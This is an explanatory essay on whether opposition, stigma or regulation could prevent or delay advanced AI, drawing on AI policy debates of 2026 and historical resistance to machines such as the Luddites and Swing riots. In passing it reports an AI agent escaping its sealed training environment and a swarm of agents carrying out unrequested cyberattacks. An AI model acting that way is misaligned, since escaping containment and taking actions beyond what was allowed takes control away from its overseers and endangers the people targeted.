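# Can Conflicts of Interest and Public Opposition Prevent Advanced AI?

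## What the dispute is about

Advanced AI is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. The term includes superintelligence, which would far exceed them. Some people expect that nobody will build advanced AI, because too many others would oppose it or humanity could never agree on it. Others expect that somebody will, because people build a technology once it is possible and rewarding, even if others object. This view is close to technological determinism, which holds that physical constraints and competition mostly determine the course of technology.

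Both views are predictions. Someone can think the world ought to stop AI and still expect that it won't, or the reverse. In practice, people's predictions often match their wishes. Amodei (2026), writing as chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the benefits are great and that AI can be built safely. These mainly support "undesirable". Only the worry about authoritarian states bears on "infeasible", since it assumes that someone else would continue.

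### Turing in 1951, Joy in 2000

People have expected opposition to advanced AI for about as long as the field has existed. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for BBC radio, the mathematician Alan Turing (1951) asked listeners to suppose that intelligent machines were possible and to consider what would follow from building them. He thought there would be great opposition unless religious toleration had come a long way since Galileo, and that intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs would object too. He thought they were probably wrong to be afraid, since they would have plenty to do in trying to understand the machines.

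In Turing's forecast, one group objects out of conviction and the other out of self-interest, and the self-interested group has probably misjudged its interests. Turing was predicting a conflict, which is a much weaker claim than predicting its outcome.

Half a century later Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, hoped the objectors would win. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves, and because small groups might be able to do enormous harm with knowledge alone, without rare materials or large plants. He thought growing computing power could make an intelligent robot possible by 2030. He considered escape into space and defensive shields, rejected both, and concluded: "The only realistic alternative I see is relinquishment." He meant limiting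 the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

Joy's best evidence that relinquishment could work was the United States' decision, made alone and without preconditions, to give up developing biological weapons. But he acknowledged that the new technologies would be harder to give up, because corporations were developing them for profit and in competition with one another, whereas governments had developed the weapons of the twentieth century in their own laboratories. He also recognized that checking whether corporations had stopped would require looking inside firms that guard their secrets. Joy's essay already contains much of the argument that technology can't be stopped.

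Joy also wrote that the future would be much less dangerous "if we could agree, as a species, what we wanted", because people might then understand what to give up. Without agreement, he foresaw an arms race. He thought stopping required agreement, whereas people who say that advanced AI will never exist because humanity can't agree on it assume that building it does. If a builder needs everyone's consent, disagreement prevents advanced AI, but if one well-funded group can go ahead alone, the same disagreement keeps the rest of the world from stopping it.

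Within weeks, a reply titled *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), first published on Extropy.org, dismissed Joy's thoughts about relinquishment as "unrealistic". In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the researcher Matthijs Maas set aside Joy's particular fears as partly outdated but returned to the underlying question of whether the world could delay or give up a powerful technology if safety required it.

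### Four questions in one

"Will anyone build advanced AI?" sounds like a single question, but an answer to it has to settle four:

1. Is it physically possible? That is, do the laws of nature allow such a machine at all?
2. Can someone build it with available means? This is technical feasibility: whether the knowledge and resources that somebody has, or could soon get, are enough.
3. Does it pay someone to build it, in money, military strength or anything else they want badly enough to bear the cost?
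4. Will others let them?

People shift from one to another without noticing. Joy describes talking to physicists around 1990 and coming away convinced that nanotechnology might not work, or at least not any time soon. The first doubt is about physics and the second is about feasibility. The difference mattered in 1999, when a physicist told him that electronics built from single molecules had become practical. The laws of physics hadn't changed, but Joy returned to the subject alarmed.

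People may also leave a profitable technology unbuilt because they think it is banned. Mechanised sawmills would presumably have been profitable in England long before anyone built them there. According to Maas, people avoided them for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

Conflating these questions distorts the historical record. Maas warns that when a state drops a promising technology, later observers tend to assume that it could never have worked, and that the state would have raced to build it if it could have. Sometimes that is true. In other cases the cause was infighting or diplomatic haggling, and in a few it seems to have been real concern about risk, treaties or public pressure. An observer who assumes every abandoned project was infeasible will never find a case of successful opposition. The opposite mistake, which flatters campaigners, is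 to credit protesters with ending a project that was failing anyway.

Philosophers have tended to answer the questions of capacity and leave the others open. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argued that superintelligence would come "absent defeaters", a proviso that covers disasters, unwillingness and active prevention. He was cautious about dates even on capacity. He thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, and that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him.

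Doubters could defend that position easily in 2010, but they no longer can. On 20 November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code and that independent mathematicians had verified it by the next day. Ten days later, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's leaders called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and looked ahead to superintelligence. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks*, Microsoft has a team with superintelligence in its name, and Meta has renamed its AI research arm similarly.

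Intellectual work includes much more than proving theorems, and people can still disagree about how far AI has to go. But someone who expects advanced AI *never* to exist now has to argue mainly that developing it will stop being worthwhile for anyone, or that other people will block it.

### Disagreement, conflict of interest, opposition

"Other people will get in the way" can mean several things, and everyday speech blurs them.

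People disagree about a technology when they hold different beliefs or values about it, whether or not they act on them. A conflict of interest exists when a technology benefits some people at the expense of others. (Lawyers use the phrase differently, for an official or adviser with divided loyalties.) Opposition is action meant to stop, slow or change a technology. Someone who tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast is expressing disapproval, which becomes opposition if they sue, strike, vote on the issue or refuse to sell land for a data centre.

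Disagreement, conflicts of interest and opposition can each occur without the other two. Suppose a hospital is considering buying a machine to read X-rays. Two doctors about to retire might disagree about whether it is accurate, with nothing at stake for either and no one taking action. Or everyone might accept that the machine is accurate and good for patients, including a young radiologist who will lose her job to it and quietly retrains. Her interests conflict with the hospital's, but she neither disagrees nor resists. Or the machine might turn out to miss fractures, and the manufacturer might admit this and join the staff in halting the installation. This would be effective opposition among people who agree and gain nothing at each other's expense.

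Some people who would lose from advanced AI, like the radiologist who retrains, will never act against it. The claim that opposition will prevent AI therefore can't rest on a count of everyone who would lose. People also act on the losses they expect, and, like Turing's intellectuals, they may expect the wrong ones.

Agreement about the danger also does not guarantee restraint. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control, and that every leading company should commit to the same. They also want shared rules so that cautious companies are not left behind (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Even if two companies agree about the danger, either could lose customers if it alone waits. Persuading them further would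 not help much, since they already agree.

### What opposition might stop, and for how long

A technology usually goes through research, when people work out how something could be done; development, when they build a working version; release, when outsiders get access; and widespread use. Developing AI today mainly means training a model, which takes a lot of compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models.

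Opponents who succeed at one of these points may have no effect at the others. Joy wanted to intervene at the research stage. A hospital that turns down an X-ray machine affects only its own use of the technology. The recent pauses by AI companies fall in between. OpenAI says that it stopped training and testing its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from the sealed-off environment where it was being trained. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic disclosed a training delay of its own in November. Both companies held back development, which is rarer and a greater sacrifice than holding back a finished product. OpenAI said its pause came "at a real competitive cost".

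With most technologies, it would make little practical difference whether opponents stopped them before or after they were developed. A drug that never reaches a pharmacy cures nobody. But a company can use an unreleased AI model internally, and some of the most valuable work the model can do there is AI research. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Even if the public won a complete ban on *releasing* advanced AI, the technology could therefore still exist and keep improving inside the companies that develop it.

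The dispute is also about what counts as success. Prevention means that nobody ever builds the technology. Delay means that somebody builds it later than they otherwise would have, and redirection means that they build it elsewhere or in another form.

Prevention is hard to find evidence for. At any given time, an observer can report only that something hasn't happened yet, so every apparent case of prevention might be a long delay.

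Examples of delay are much easier to find, and delay doesn't always need opponents. Maas suggests that neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI, may have arrived decades late because early money and attention went to symbolic AI, which works by manipulating explicit symbols and rules. His survey also gives an example of redirection in AI. In the early 1990s DARPA, the American military's research agency, ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the funding to more applied computing, such as modelling nuclear explosions. Redirection can also be geographical. Amodei fears that a halt in democratic countries would leave the technology to authoritarian powers.

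Sorted this way, the public argument of late 2026 is mostly about delay. Amodei's "pacing" is meant to give companies time to make their models safe and outside evaluators time to confirm it, but it explicitly excludes a halt to training or technical progress. He thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rejects Amodei's view that a pause is infeasible and undesirable, and proposes a far longer delay. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate an international slowdown with China, since making the risk very small would take many years. If the talks fail and China seems set on racing regardless, he thinks development should resume, as slowly as possible without losing the race.

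OpenAI proposes limiting how far AI may exceed human abilities and raising the limit as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Constantin points out that OpenAI has not said what the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that did not.

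## The argument that people would not allow advanced AI to be built

People who expect opposition to prevent advanced AI seldom spell out the whole argument. It needs at least four premises:

1. Many people will come to see advanced AI as contrary to their interests or values.
2. Enough of them will act on that view.
3. Their action will cut developers off from something they need, such as money, skilled staff, computer chips or legal permission.
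4. No developer anywhere will escape.

If all the premises are true, nobody will build advanced AI. But the last premise is much stronger than the others. It must hold for every developer, including one in a country where nobody protests, for as long as anyone could build the technology. Someone who predicts only a delay does not need this premise, since hindering the leading developers for a while would be enough.

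### Chalmers's defeaters

Chalmers left room for this argument when he concluded that superintelligence would come within centuries "absent defeaters". He defined a defeater as anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. He deliberately kept the definition narrow, because if a defeater were anything that prevents superintelligence, his conclusion would amount to little more than that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it. Under his definition, a lack of capacity is not a defeater, so his argument fails if people turn out to lack it.

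He assumes that people who can do something will do it if they want to enough and circumstances are reasonably favourable. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy or money. He divides motivational defeaters, which concern what people want, into disinclination, where people who could build the technology don't care to, and active prevention, where others stop them, perhaps by "legal, financial, and military means". He thought motivational defeaters were the most likely kind, though he found it far from obvious that there would be any.

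Reluctance to build advanced AI is a weak obstacle on its own. Chalmers imagines that most humans might not want to create AI as the event draws closer, but few people would be involved in creating it anyway. If one well-funded laboratory still wants to build it, other people's reluctance matters only if they interfere or withhold something the laboratory needs. The argument therefore depends mainly on active prevention, and Chalmers considers it "not obvious that such prevention could be successful indefinitely".

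In a footnote, Chalmers recalls a discussion with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy. Someone asked whether the military or another part of the government might try to prevent the creation of AI because of the risk of an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever more intelligent machines. The consensus was that they would not, because doing so would only make a foreign power more likely to create AI first. Chalmers adds that an arms race might follow, because American officials would fear a Chinese system far more than their own.

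The cadets would not make that decision, and they were considering whether America would stop alone. A joint halt with China would remove the reason they gave. Still, they anticipated the worry Amodei has raised about authoritarian states.

Chalmers later answered 26 commentaries on his paper. Three committed sceptics examined his premises in detail, and all three disputed whether advanced AI could be built. Selmer Bringsjord appealed to the theory of computation, Drew McDermott to limits on how far each generation of machines could improve on the last, and Arkady Plotnitsky to the complexity of the brain. None of these objections concerns the obstacle that Chalmers thought most likely.

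### How stigma might starve AI of resources

In 2023 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller made the argument in more detail. He argued that forecasters think hard about how difficult advanced AI is to build but assume that money and talent will keep coming. He thought a moral backlash could interrupt the supply of both and make advanced AI much less likely by 2043.

On his account, the backlash begins with harm from ordinary AI. Lawyers, accountants and programmers who lose their jobs will be educated and politically engaged, and they'll have time to organise. Sexual uses of AI will disgust both religious conservatives and feminists. Terrorists or stalkers will use drones and self-driving cars as weapons. The public already fears thinking machines after generations of films about them, so these events only have to direct that fear at the AI industry.

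People then come to see AI as evil rather than just risky. Miller says moral disgust spreads from the product to the researcher and then to anyone who does business with either. Researchers would feel it first. They are used to prestige and not to being hated, and many could move to well-paid work in computer games or cybersecurity. Investors would react next, and the share price of a large company that owned a small, despised AI laboratory would fall until the company closed or sold the laboratory. Chip suppliers, cloud providers, banks and law firms would drop AI companies as customers to protect their own reputations.

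In Miller's account, legal bans come last, because governments find it easier to ban what people already think shameful. His examples are chemical weapons after the First World War and human cloning in the 1990s. He also expects stigma to help with enforcement. If most people thought building advanced AI was evil, they would report colleagues and neighbours who tried to build it, and governments would not need to watch every computer.

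None of this requires violence, which Miller thought would discredit the movement. He didn't think it required billions of activists either, since a few million committed people would vastly outnumber the AI industry. He predicted a delay, perhaps of decades, and called it an open question whether the instinct to stigmatise could work on a global scale.

His account explains how people with no formal power over a company might still hurt it, through its bank or its engineers' families. But such pressure works only where developers depend on people who share the disgust. A laboratory loses little from strangers' disapproval if its government, investors and suppliers all approve of its work.

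In a strong reply, one reader pointed out that, by Miller's reasoning about sex, governments should have banned the internet and video games long ago, yet both survived the stigma they attracted. The same reader thought Miller had left out the most important factor, how much people stood to gain. Human cloning offered uncertain benefits and needed specialised techniques, whereas the whole economy uses computing power, and it is hard to define "doing AI".

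Miller answered that the great benefits of advanced AI were speculative, and that stigma would change how people judged them anyway. He said intelligence research and behaviour genetics had also shown great promise before political hostility crushed them. This answer was stronger in 2023 than it is now. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes Anthropic preparing to sell shares to the public while boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. That figure is a sales pitch, but funding will continue as long as investors believe such pitches.

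Another reader expected at least one country to consider advanced AI necessary for national security. Miller replied that only the United States was then a significant competitor, so American companies could end the race by withdrawing. By September 2026, Amodei was proposing coordination with China as a step in any worldwide slowdown, which would make little sense if the United States were the only significant competitor.

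The most worrying reply for Miller's side came from a reader who agreed with him, and who pointed out that workers can threaten to strike only while employers need them. If the public doesn't realize that AI will take most jobs until shortly before it can, workers may have already lost their leverage by the time the backlash arrives.

Public anger can also lead to restrictions on the wrong things. A scandal about sexual chatbots might produce a law against them, which would satisfy many angry people without restricting the training of more capable models. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei similarly complained that the backlash then forming was unfocused and too concerned with data centres' water use. As the head of an AI company, he has an interest in calling restrictions misguided, but Miller's mechanism does depend on anger about current AI leading to restrictions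 on more advanced AI.

### Many people will object, but will they act?

The easiest premise to accept is that many people will see advanced AI as a threat, and polls already find widespread worry. The machine-learning researcher David Krueger, who founded a campaign group called Evitable, argues that people can object to advanced AI without believing it will cause human extinction. They would not be very reassured to hear that AI will take everyone's jobs but remain under its makers' control. Many also dislike the idea of humans becoming obsolete, even if the machines are safe. The premise would be false if most people received large benefits before they suffered losses, or if they got used to AI as it spread. Krueger concedes that people's wish to remain the most intelligent species could change over time.

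Acting on an objection is harder than having one. One sceptic of public opinion observed that most people hate getting up for work on Monday but do it anyway. Opposition to AI will matter politically only if enough voters care more about AI than about prices or health care, and politicians expect to lose their seats over it.

In *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction*, Kuperman (2026) doubts that politicians will act without such pressure. Majorities of Americans have supported legalising marijuana since 2013, yet it remains illegal under federal law. More Americans have supported than opposed ending the Cuba embargo since 1999, but it remains in place. Asbestos kills thousands of Americans a year, but the Environmental Protection Agency did not ban chrysotile asbestos until 2024. Campaigners for AI regulation also face an industry whose allies have pledged billions of dollars for elections.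 Kuperman concludes that people who want strict regulation must elect different politicians rather than wait for frightening events to change the minds of current ones.

His examples support something slightly different from what he takes from them. Marijuana and Cuba are both cases in which a *prohibition* outlived its public support. Congress tends to leave existing law in place, whatever that law happens to be. At present this favours AI developers, because no law forbids advanced AI. If Congress ever passed a ban, the same inertia would help to protect it. (Marijuana is also a reminder that a ban can survive on paper while millions of people ignore it.)

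Some campaigners think most politicians would also rather not run the risk of superintelligence but are afraid to be the first to say so. If so, public concern would only have to make it politically safe for them to speak. This is more hopeful than waiting for AI to decide elections, but it assumes that politicians' private worries are common and strong enough to outweigh what donors and defence officials tell them. Amodei noted in January 2026 that public concern had not yet turned into policy.

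### Is stopping AI politically feasible?

Many people who worry about AI have long believed that asking for a halt is a waste of effort. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* reports their repeated advice that a pause "isn't politically feasible", that a radical demand would alienate potential supporters, and that campaigners should settle for nudges. The essay contrasts this advice with what happened to California's Senate Bill 1047. The 2024 bill applied only to very large or expensive models, and much of it clarified how an ordinary legal standard of care applied to them. The governor vetoed it. Modest demands can evidently fail too, though a larger one might not have worked either.

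In January 2026, Amodei described stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, as "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the method for building powerful AI is simple, so if one company doesn't build it, others will do so nearly as fast. He saw no way to persuade authoritarian countries to stop as well, because AI was so valuable and nobody could enforce an agreement. He thought only a "slight moderation" of the pace was possible.

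Critics noticed that Amodei's essay is inconsistent about predicting from general principles. He is sceptical of people who predict this way that AI will turn against humanity, because real AI systems keep surprising their builders. Yet he relies on general principles himself when he predicts that governments can't agree to slow down. Nobody has tried to negotiate such an agreement with full knowledge of what advanced AI can do, and a serious accident might change what governments are willing to accept.

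Events soon changed Amodei's own mind. Within eight months, he went from considering a slowdown untenable to writing, by September, that companies must slow the pace at which they improve AI. He cited AI's growing role in its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents that had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. Karpf reports that Altman and the head of SpaceX, Elon Musk, responded favourably. Amodei still thinks a full stop is infeasible, so his change of mind is better evidence that advanced AI could be delayed than that it could be prevented. But it suggests that people should be wary of treating any judgement about political feasibility as permanent.

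Karpf, who studies what technology executives write about themselves, rejects the idea that advanced AI is inevitable. He thinks new technologies develop where there is money to be made, and that regulation helps decide where that is. He also notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to pace it. That is a reasonable ground for suspicion, but it doesn't settle whether the other competitors would stop.

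Krueger makes the boldest claim on the other side, that the barriers to stopping AI are political rather than technical. Advanced AI depends on enormous numbers of specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain, and he argues that governments could get rid of both the chips and the factories that make them. He even thinks a halt would be easier to achieve than careful regulation, because "stop" is a simple demand, whereas regulation requires the public to trust experts with details that few people can check.

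Krueger also expects opinion to change abruptly. Society may go from being too unconcerned to act to being so alarmed that scrapping advanced chips seems moderate. If so, today's lack of support for a halt is weak evidence about support next year. But inaction now is equally consistent with no backlash ever coming, so his forecast is hard to test until it either comes true or it is too late for a backlash to matter.

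His point about chips is stronger, and Amodei's own proposals support it. Amodei calls a substantial slowdown untenable, but in the same essay he wants to hold back authoritarian states for a few years by denying them chips and chipmaking equipment. He says that export controls on chips "appear to mostly just work". If one group of governments can slow another by controlling chips, then developers depend on something that outsiders can take away. It is therefore plausible that opponents could cut off the resources developers need, as long as training advanced AI continues to require chips that few firms can make. They could not do so if developers learned to manage with much less compute, or if a government that wanted advanced AI built its own chip supply.

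"Political, not technical" also says nothing about how high the barrier is. Ending all wars faces no technical barrier either.

### Why one developer is enough

Some of the clearest arguments against relying on ordinary opposition come from people who want AI stopped. Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned about superintelligence for decades and thinks it would kill everyone. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he argues that a ban has to be effective everywhere to accomplish anything, because if data centres were legal only in Iceland, developers could still create superintelligence there.

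Yudkowsky also argues that pressure on one lab leader or company would not stop AI research. If Demis Hassabis decided to shut down Google DeepMind, Google would replace him. If Google's founders closed all of its AI research, the researchers would join other companies. If a government ruined one AI company, its competitors would buy the chips it had planned to use. A local campaign that stops one coal-fired power station leaves a little less carbon dioxide in the air even if every other campaign fails, but on Yudkowsky's view, halting 5 per cent of AI research would only delay the same disaster slightly.

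This is also a serious problem for the stigma argument. If shame drove half of all AI researchers into other work, the remaining half would become more valuable, and companies that don't mind the stigma could probably hire them by paying more. When opposition removes some developers, it leaves more chips and customers for the rest, unless it also reduces the total number of chips and customers available.

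Politicians have run into the same difficulty. When supporters of a proposed national ban on new data centres asked Yudkowsky for his opinion, he told them that AI could take an American's job just as easily from a data centre abroad. They later added a ban on exporting AI chips to countries without similar rules. This would extend the proposal's reach considerably, but it would not affect chips that a country already had or could make itself. Yudkowsky proposes a treaty that would put all the specialised chips in a limited number of data centres under international supervision, with states prepared to destroy an illegal data centre if diplomacy failed.

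*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that governments would not reject a ban if they understood the threat. A government that expected superintelligence to kill its own people would have no reason to build it and strong reason to help stop others. The supplement cites North Korea, which developed nuclear weapons in defiance of international law but has not used them, because nobody wins a nuclear war. But North Korea held back only after it had built its weapons, and if superintelligence is as dangerous as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, building it would already be going too far.

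Their answer also relies on a very different objection from those most people have to AI. If superintelligence would kill everyone, including its builders, there is no conflict of interest, and the task is to convince people of the danger. Job losses do create conflicts of interest. A government might fear unemployment at home and still want AI for its army, and a company's owners can grow rich from the AI that replaces their employees. Such conflicts produce many opponents of AI, but they also guarantee that someone has a reason to keep building it.

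The argument is therefore weakest where it moves from widespread dislike of AI to the conclusion that every developer would be stopped. More dislike of the usual kind would not be enough, because people who gain from AI could accept that it hurts others and still want it built. Fear of a disaster that spares nobody might be enough, but only if every government able to build advanced AI shared that fear for a long time. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from the same supplement, describes preventing superintelligence for decades. A single capable government that thought the warnings exaggerated, or trusted its own engineers to keep control, could build it while everyone else abstained.

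## When those who stand to lose can block a new machine

Guilds, crowds and governments have often blocked machines that would have made their societies richer. The people who gain from such a machine could compensate everyone who loses and still come out ahead, but they rarely do. The losers therefore have reason to fight it, and they are sometimes much better at politics than the people who gain.

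### Why a few losers can beat many winners

Suppose a machine makes cloth a penny cheaper for a million households and puts 500 cloth finishers out of work. Hardly anyone will attend a meeting to save a penny, but each finisher can see ruin coming and probably knows many of the others. The economist Mancur Olson used this kind of reasoning to explain how small groups defend their privileges at everyone else's expense.

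*Technological Inertia in Economic History* (Mokyr, 1992) applies Olson's reasoning to resistance to new machines. People resist harder when they have a valuable skill or piece of equipment that has no other use. They organise more easily when they live close together, work in an old trade with its own institutions and have acted together before, perhaps over wages.

Those who stand to lose also need the decision to be made somewhere they can win. In a market, a cheaper method usually displaces a more expensive one, whatever the displaced workers think. Mokyr (1996), in *Innovation and Its Enemies*, therefore describes resistance as an attempt to move the decision out of the market. He models a society's choice as a weighted mixture of three rules: the market decides, an authorised body such as a parliament or court decides, or the public votes. People's influence on a market depends on how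 much they spend, but in a referendum everyone counts equally. The same machine could therefore be adopted under one rule and rejected under another, so much of the struggle is over which rule will apply.

Guilds, the associations that controlled many trades in European towns, were often able to block new machines. In 1561 a Nuremberg coppersmith invented an improved lathe. Under the influence of a rival guild, the city council made him promise not to sell it outside his own craft, then threatened to imprison anyone who sold one. The scribes' guilds were less successful against the printing press in the 1460s. Mokyr suggests this was because the benefits of printing were vast and scribes could find other work as clerks. Once printers had their own guilds, they also blocked new machines. As late as 1772, Basel's master printers used the law to stop Wilhelm Haas from building a heavier press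 with metal parts.

The longest delay in Mokyr's account was to the gig mill, a machine that raised the nap on woollen cloth. Parliament banned it in 1551 and repealed the ban only in 1809. Some clothiers used gig mills before the repeal, but Mokyr still considers the ban a classic case of successful resistance. The ban did not save the workers in the end. In the west of England, where they were best organised, the woollen industry lost out to other regions and declined.

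### When the ruler is the one who loses

Some rulers resist new machines even though they could collect more tax from a richer country. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, explain that a new technology can make a ruler easier to overthrow by enriching a rival group or bringing discontented workers together in cities. They call this the political replacement effect.

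Compensation fails here because the new rulers could promise the old ones a pension, but the old rulers couldn't enforce that promise after losing power. Rulers who expect to keep power don't need such a promise, because they can tax the gains. Acemoglu and Robinson therefore think that people who fear losing political power are a bigger obstacle than people who expect to lose only money. Britain's landowners, for example, did not block industrialisation even though it hurt land values.

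In their model, a ruler decides whether to adopt a technology that multiplies output by α. Citizens then decide whether to replace the ruler, which may be cheap or costly depending partly on luck. The ruler's average advantage over a challenger is μ if the technology arrives, and a larger amount, γμ, if nothing changes. The ruler adopts when

α × (½ + μ) ≥ ½ + γμ − (α − 1)

The expression in brackets on the left is the ruler's chance of surviving after adoption, and the whole right-hand side is the chance of surviving after blocking. Both chances are limited to between 0 and 1. The final term, α − 1, reflects citizens' resentment of a ruler who withholds a richer life that a successor would provide.

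Suppose the technology raises output by 10 per cent, and that the ruler's advantage is three times as large without it:

| Ruler's advantage after adopting (μ) | Chance of survival if ruler adopts | Chance of survival if ruler blocks | Better choice for ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (0) | 50% | 40% | Adopt |
| Moderate (0.2) | 70% | 100% | Block |
| Very large (0.5) | 100% | 100% | Adopt |

A ruler with strong competitors adopts new technology because citizens would probably throw out one who didn't. A completely secure ruler also adopts it, since it brings in more revenue and poses no threat. Rulers in between may block it, because they are strong enough to do so and insecure enough to want to. They are more likely to block it if holding power brings them other income, such as rents from land worked by serfs, and less likely to if a more advanced country might invade.

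Railways are the best example. Emperor Francis I of Austria refused to approve a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country", and the empire got its first line only after he died in 1835. In Russia, Acemoglu and Robinson count only one railway line built under Nicholas I, who reigned from 1825 to 1855. At least two opened, a short one to the palace at Tsarskoye Selo and one from St Petersburg to Moscow, but that was still very little for so large an empire. Officials feared that industry would gather revolutionary workers in cities and that railways would help them travel.

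Neither government held out for long. Russia changed course after defeat in the Crimean War persuaded the next tsar that backwardness was dangerous, and Austria changed course after the revolution of 1848. Their fears had some basis, since industrialisation did bring unrest to Russia's cities, and a revolution followed in 1905.

The historians whom Acemoglu and Robinson quote give good evidence of rulers' motives, but it is much harder to tell how secure each ruler was. Nicholas personally appointed every minister, and nobody could make policy without his agreement, so he seems to have been entrenched enough not to fear railways. Without an independent measure of security, we risk calling a ruler insecure just because he blocked something. Acemoglu and Robinson admit that their historical interpretations are "necessarily speculative" and call for proper measurement.

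### The Luddites, 1811–1816

Most people who lose from a machine don't have a tsar's powers. The English workers known as Luddites, after the mythical leader Ned Ludd, relied on hammers and the support of their neighbours.

Many Luddites objected more to how employers used machines than to the machines themselves. According to Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, the protests began in February 1811, when stocking knitters at Arnold, near Nottingham, broke into workshops, removed wires from the knitting frames and left the wires in churches as leverage. They wanted better rates of pay, wages in cash and an end to the hiring of untrained workers. When employers refused, the knitters smashed about 60 frames in one night. That November, attackers at nearby Bulwell destroyed a hosier's wide frames, which employers used to replace men with cheaper female labour, but left his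 standard frames alone.

In the first year, the Luddites destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 25,000 frames in the Midlands. By early 1812 the movement had reached Yorkshire, where workers attacked shearing frames, and Lancashire, where they attacked power looms. Within two weeks, workers around Leeds had destroyed most of the shearing frames in all but the largest mills, or frightened the owners into disabling them.

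The government sent about 12,000 soldiers against the Luddites, more than Wellington had at the start of his campaign against the French in Portugal and Spain. Parliament raised the maximum penalty for frame-breaking from 14 years' transportation to death. According to The National Archives, the authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813. Smaller outbreaks continued into 1816, but Griffin concludes that repression and the Luddites' inability to undermine the factory system effectively ended organised machine-breaking in the clothing trades.

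Some groups won higher wages for a time, and a few owners put off buying machines, but a lasting effect on technology is hard to find. Handloom weavers, who had as much to lose as anyone, smashed another 1,000 or so power looms in Lancashire in 1826. Mokyr judges that they did not slow the power loom's adoption.

### Captain Swing, 1830–1832

Farm labourers had more success against the threshing machine. Threshing, or beating grain loose from its husks, had provided up to half of their winter income, and a horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive. In August 1830 a group in Kent began destroying the machines. Magistrates sentenced the first offenders to only four days in jail. Labourers elsewhere took the light sentence as vindication, and the attacks spread. Threatening letters were signed "Swing".

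*Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) counts more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties, including arson, looting and attacks on officials. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone. The army put down the unrest, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, though the authorities carried out only a small fraction.

Caprettini and Voth used newspaper advertisements and farming surveys to find out which of 9,674 parishes had threshing machines. Riots broke out in 26.1 per cent of parishes with a machine and 13.6 per cent of those without. This comparison alone can't show whether the machines caused the riots. Both may have happened to be common in the same places, and farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble.

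Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, which English farmers tended to grow on lighter soils. Parishes with light soil therefore had more machines, for reasons unrelated to how angry their labourers were. These parishes also had more Swing riots, although they hadn't been more riotous before. This is good evidence that the machines helped cause the riots.

The size of the effect is much less certain. A simple comparison links each additional machine to about 0.4 more riots, while the soil method gives an estimate of more than six. Caprettini and Voth attribute much of the gap to missing data. Their data clearly missed many machines, since only 36 of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked threshing machines had advertised one.

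Other sources of income also mattered. The link between machines and riots was only about a third as strong in parishes closer to manufacturing towns, where labourers could look for other work. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed the commons on which labourers used to graze animals. Caprettini and Voth treat both results as suggestive because they couldn't apply the soil test to them.

Mokyr thinks the Swing riots slowed the spread of threshing machines, and historians have found that the machines didn't return to most of southern England in similar numbers for about a generation. The abstract of a 2017 working paper, *Rage Against the Machines*, makes the stronger claim that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the affected areas. That claim deserves less weight than the rest because the published article of the same title doesn't repeat it.

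### Whose side was the state on?

Mokyr calls the attitude of the authorities "crucial", because resistance takes place outside the market. Most of these cases fit his view. The Nuremberg turners had the city council on their side, and opponents of the gig mill had an Act of Parliament, while the Luddites faced 12,000 soldiers. Mokyr argues that Britain also had plenty of resistance to overcome during the Industrial Revolution, and that its advantage was a government that consistently sided with innovators.

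Authorities can also give way because they are frightened. In September 1789, early in the French Revolution, a crowd in Troyes killed the mayor, partly for favouring machines. The next day the town's rulers banned mechanised spinning. Mokyr suspects that resistance worked better in France than in Britain, though he says the difference is hard to measure. Opposition from French armourers hurt Honoré Blanc, who pioneered muskets with interchangeable parts, a method that later became famous as the American system of manufacturing.

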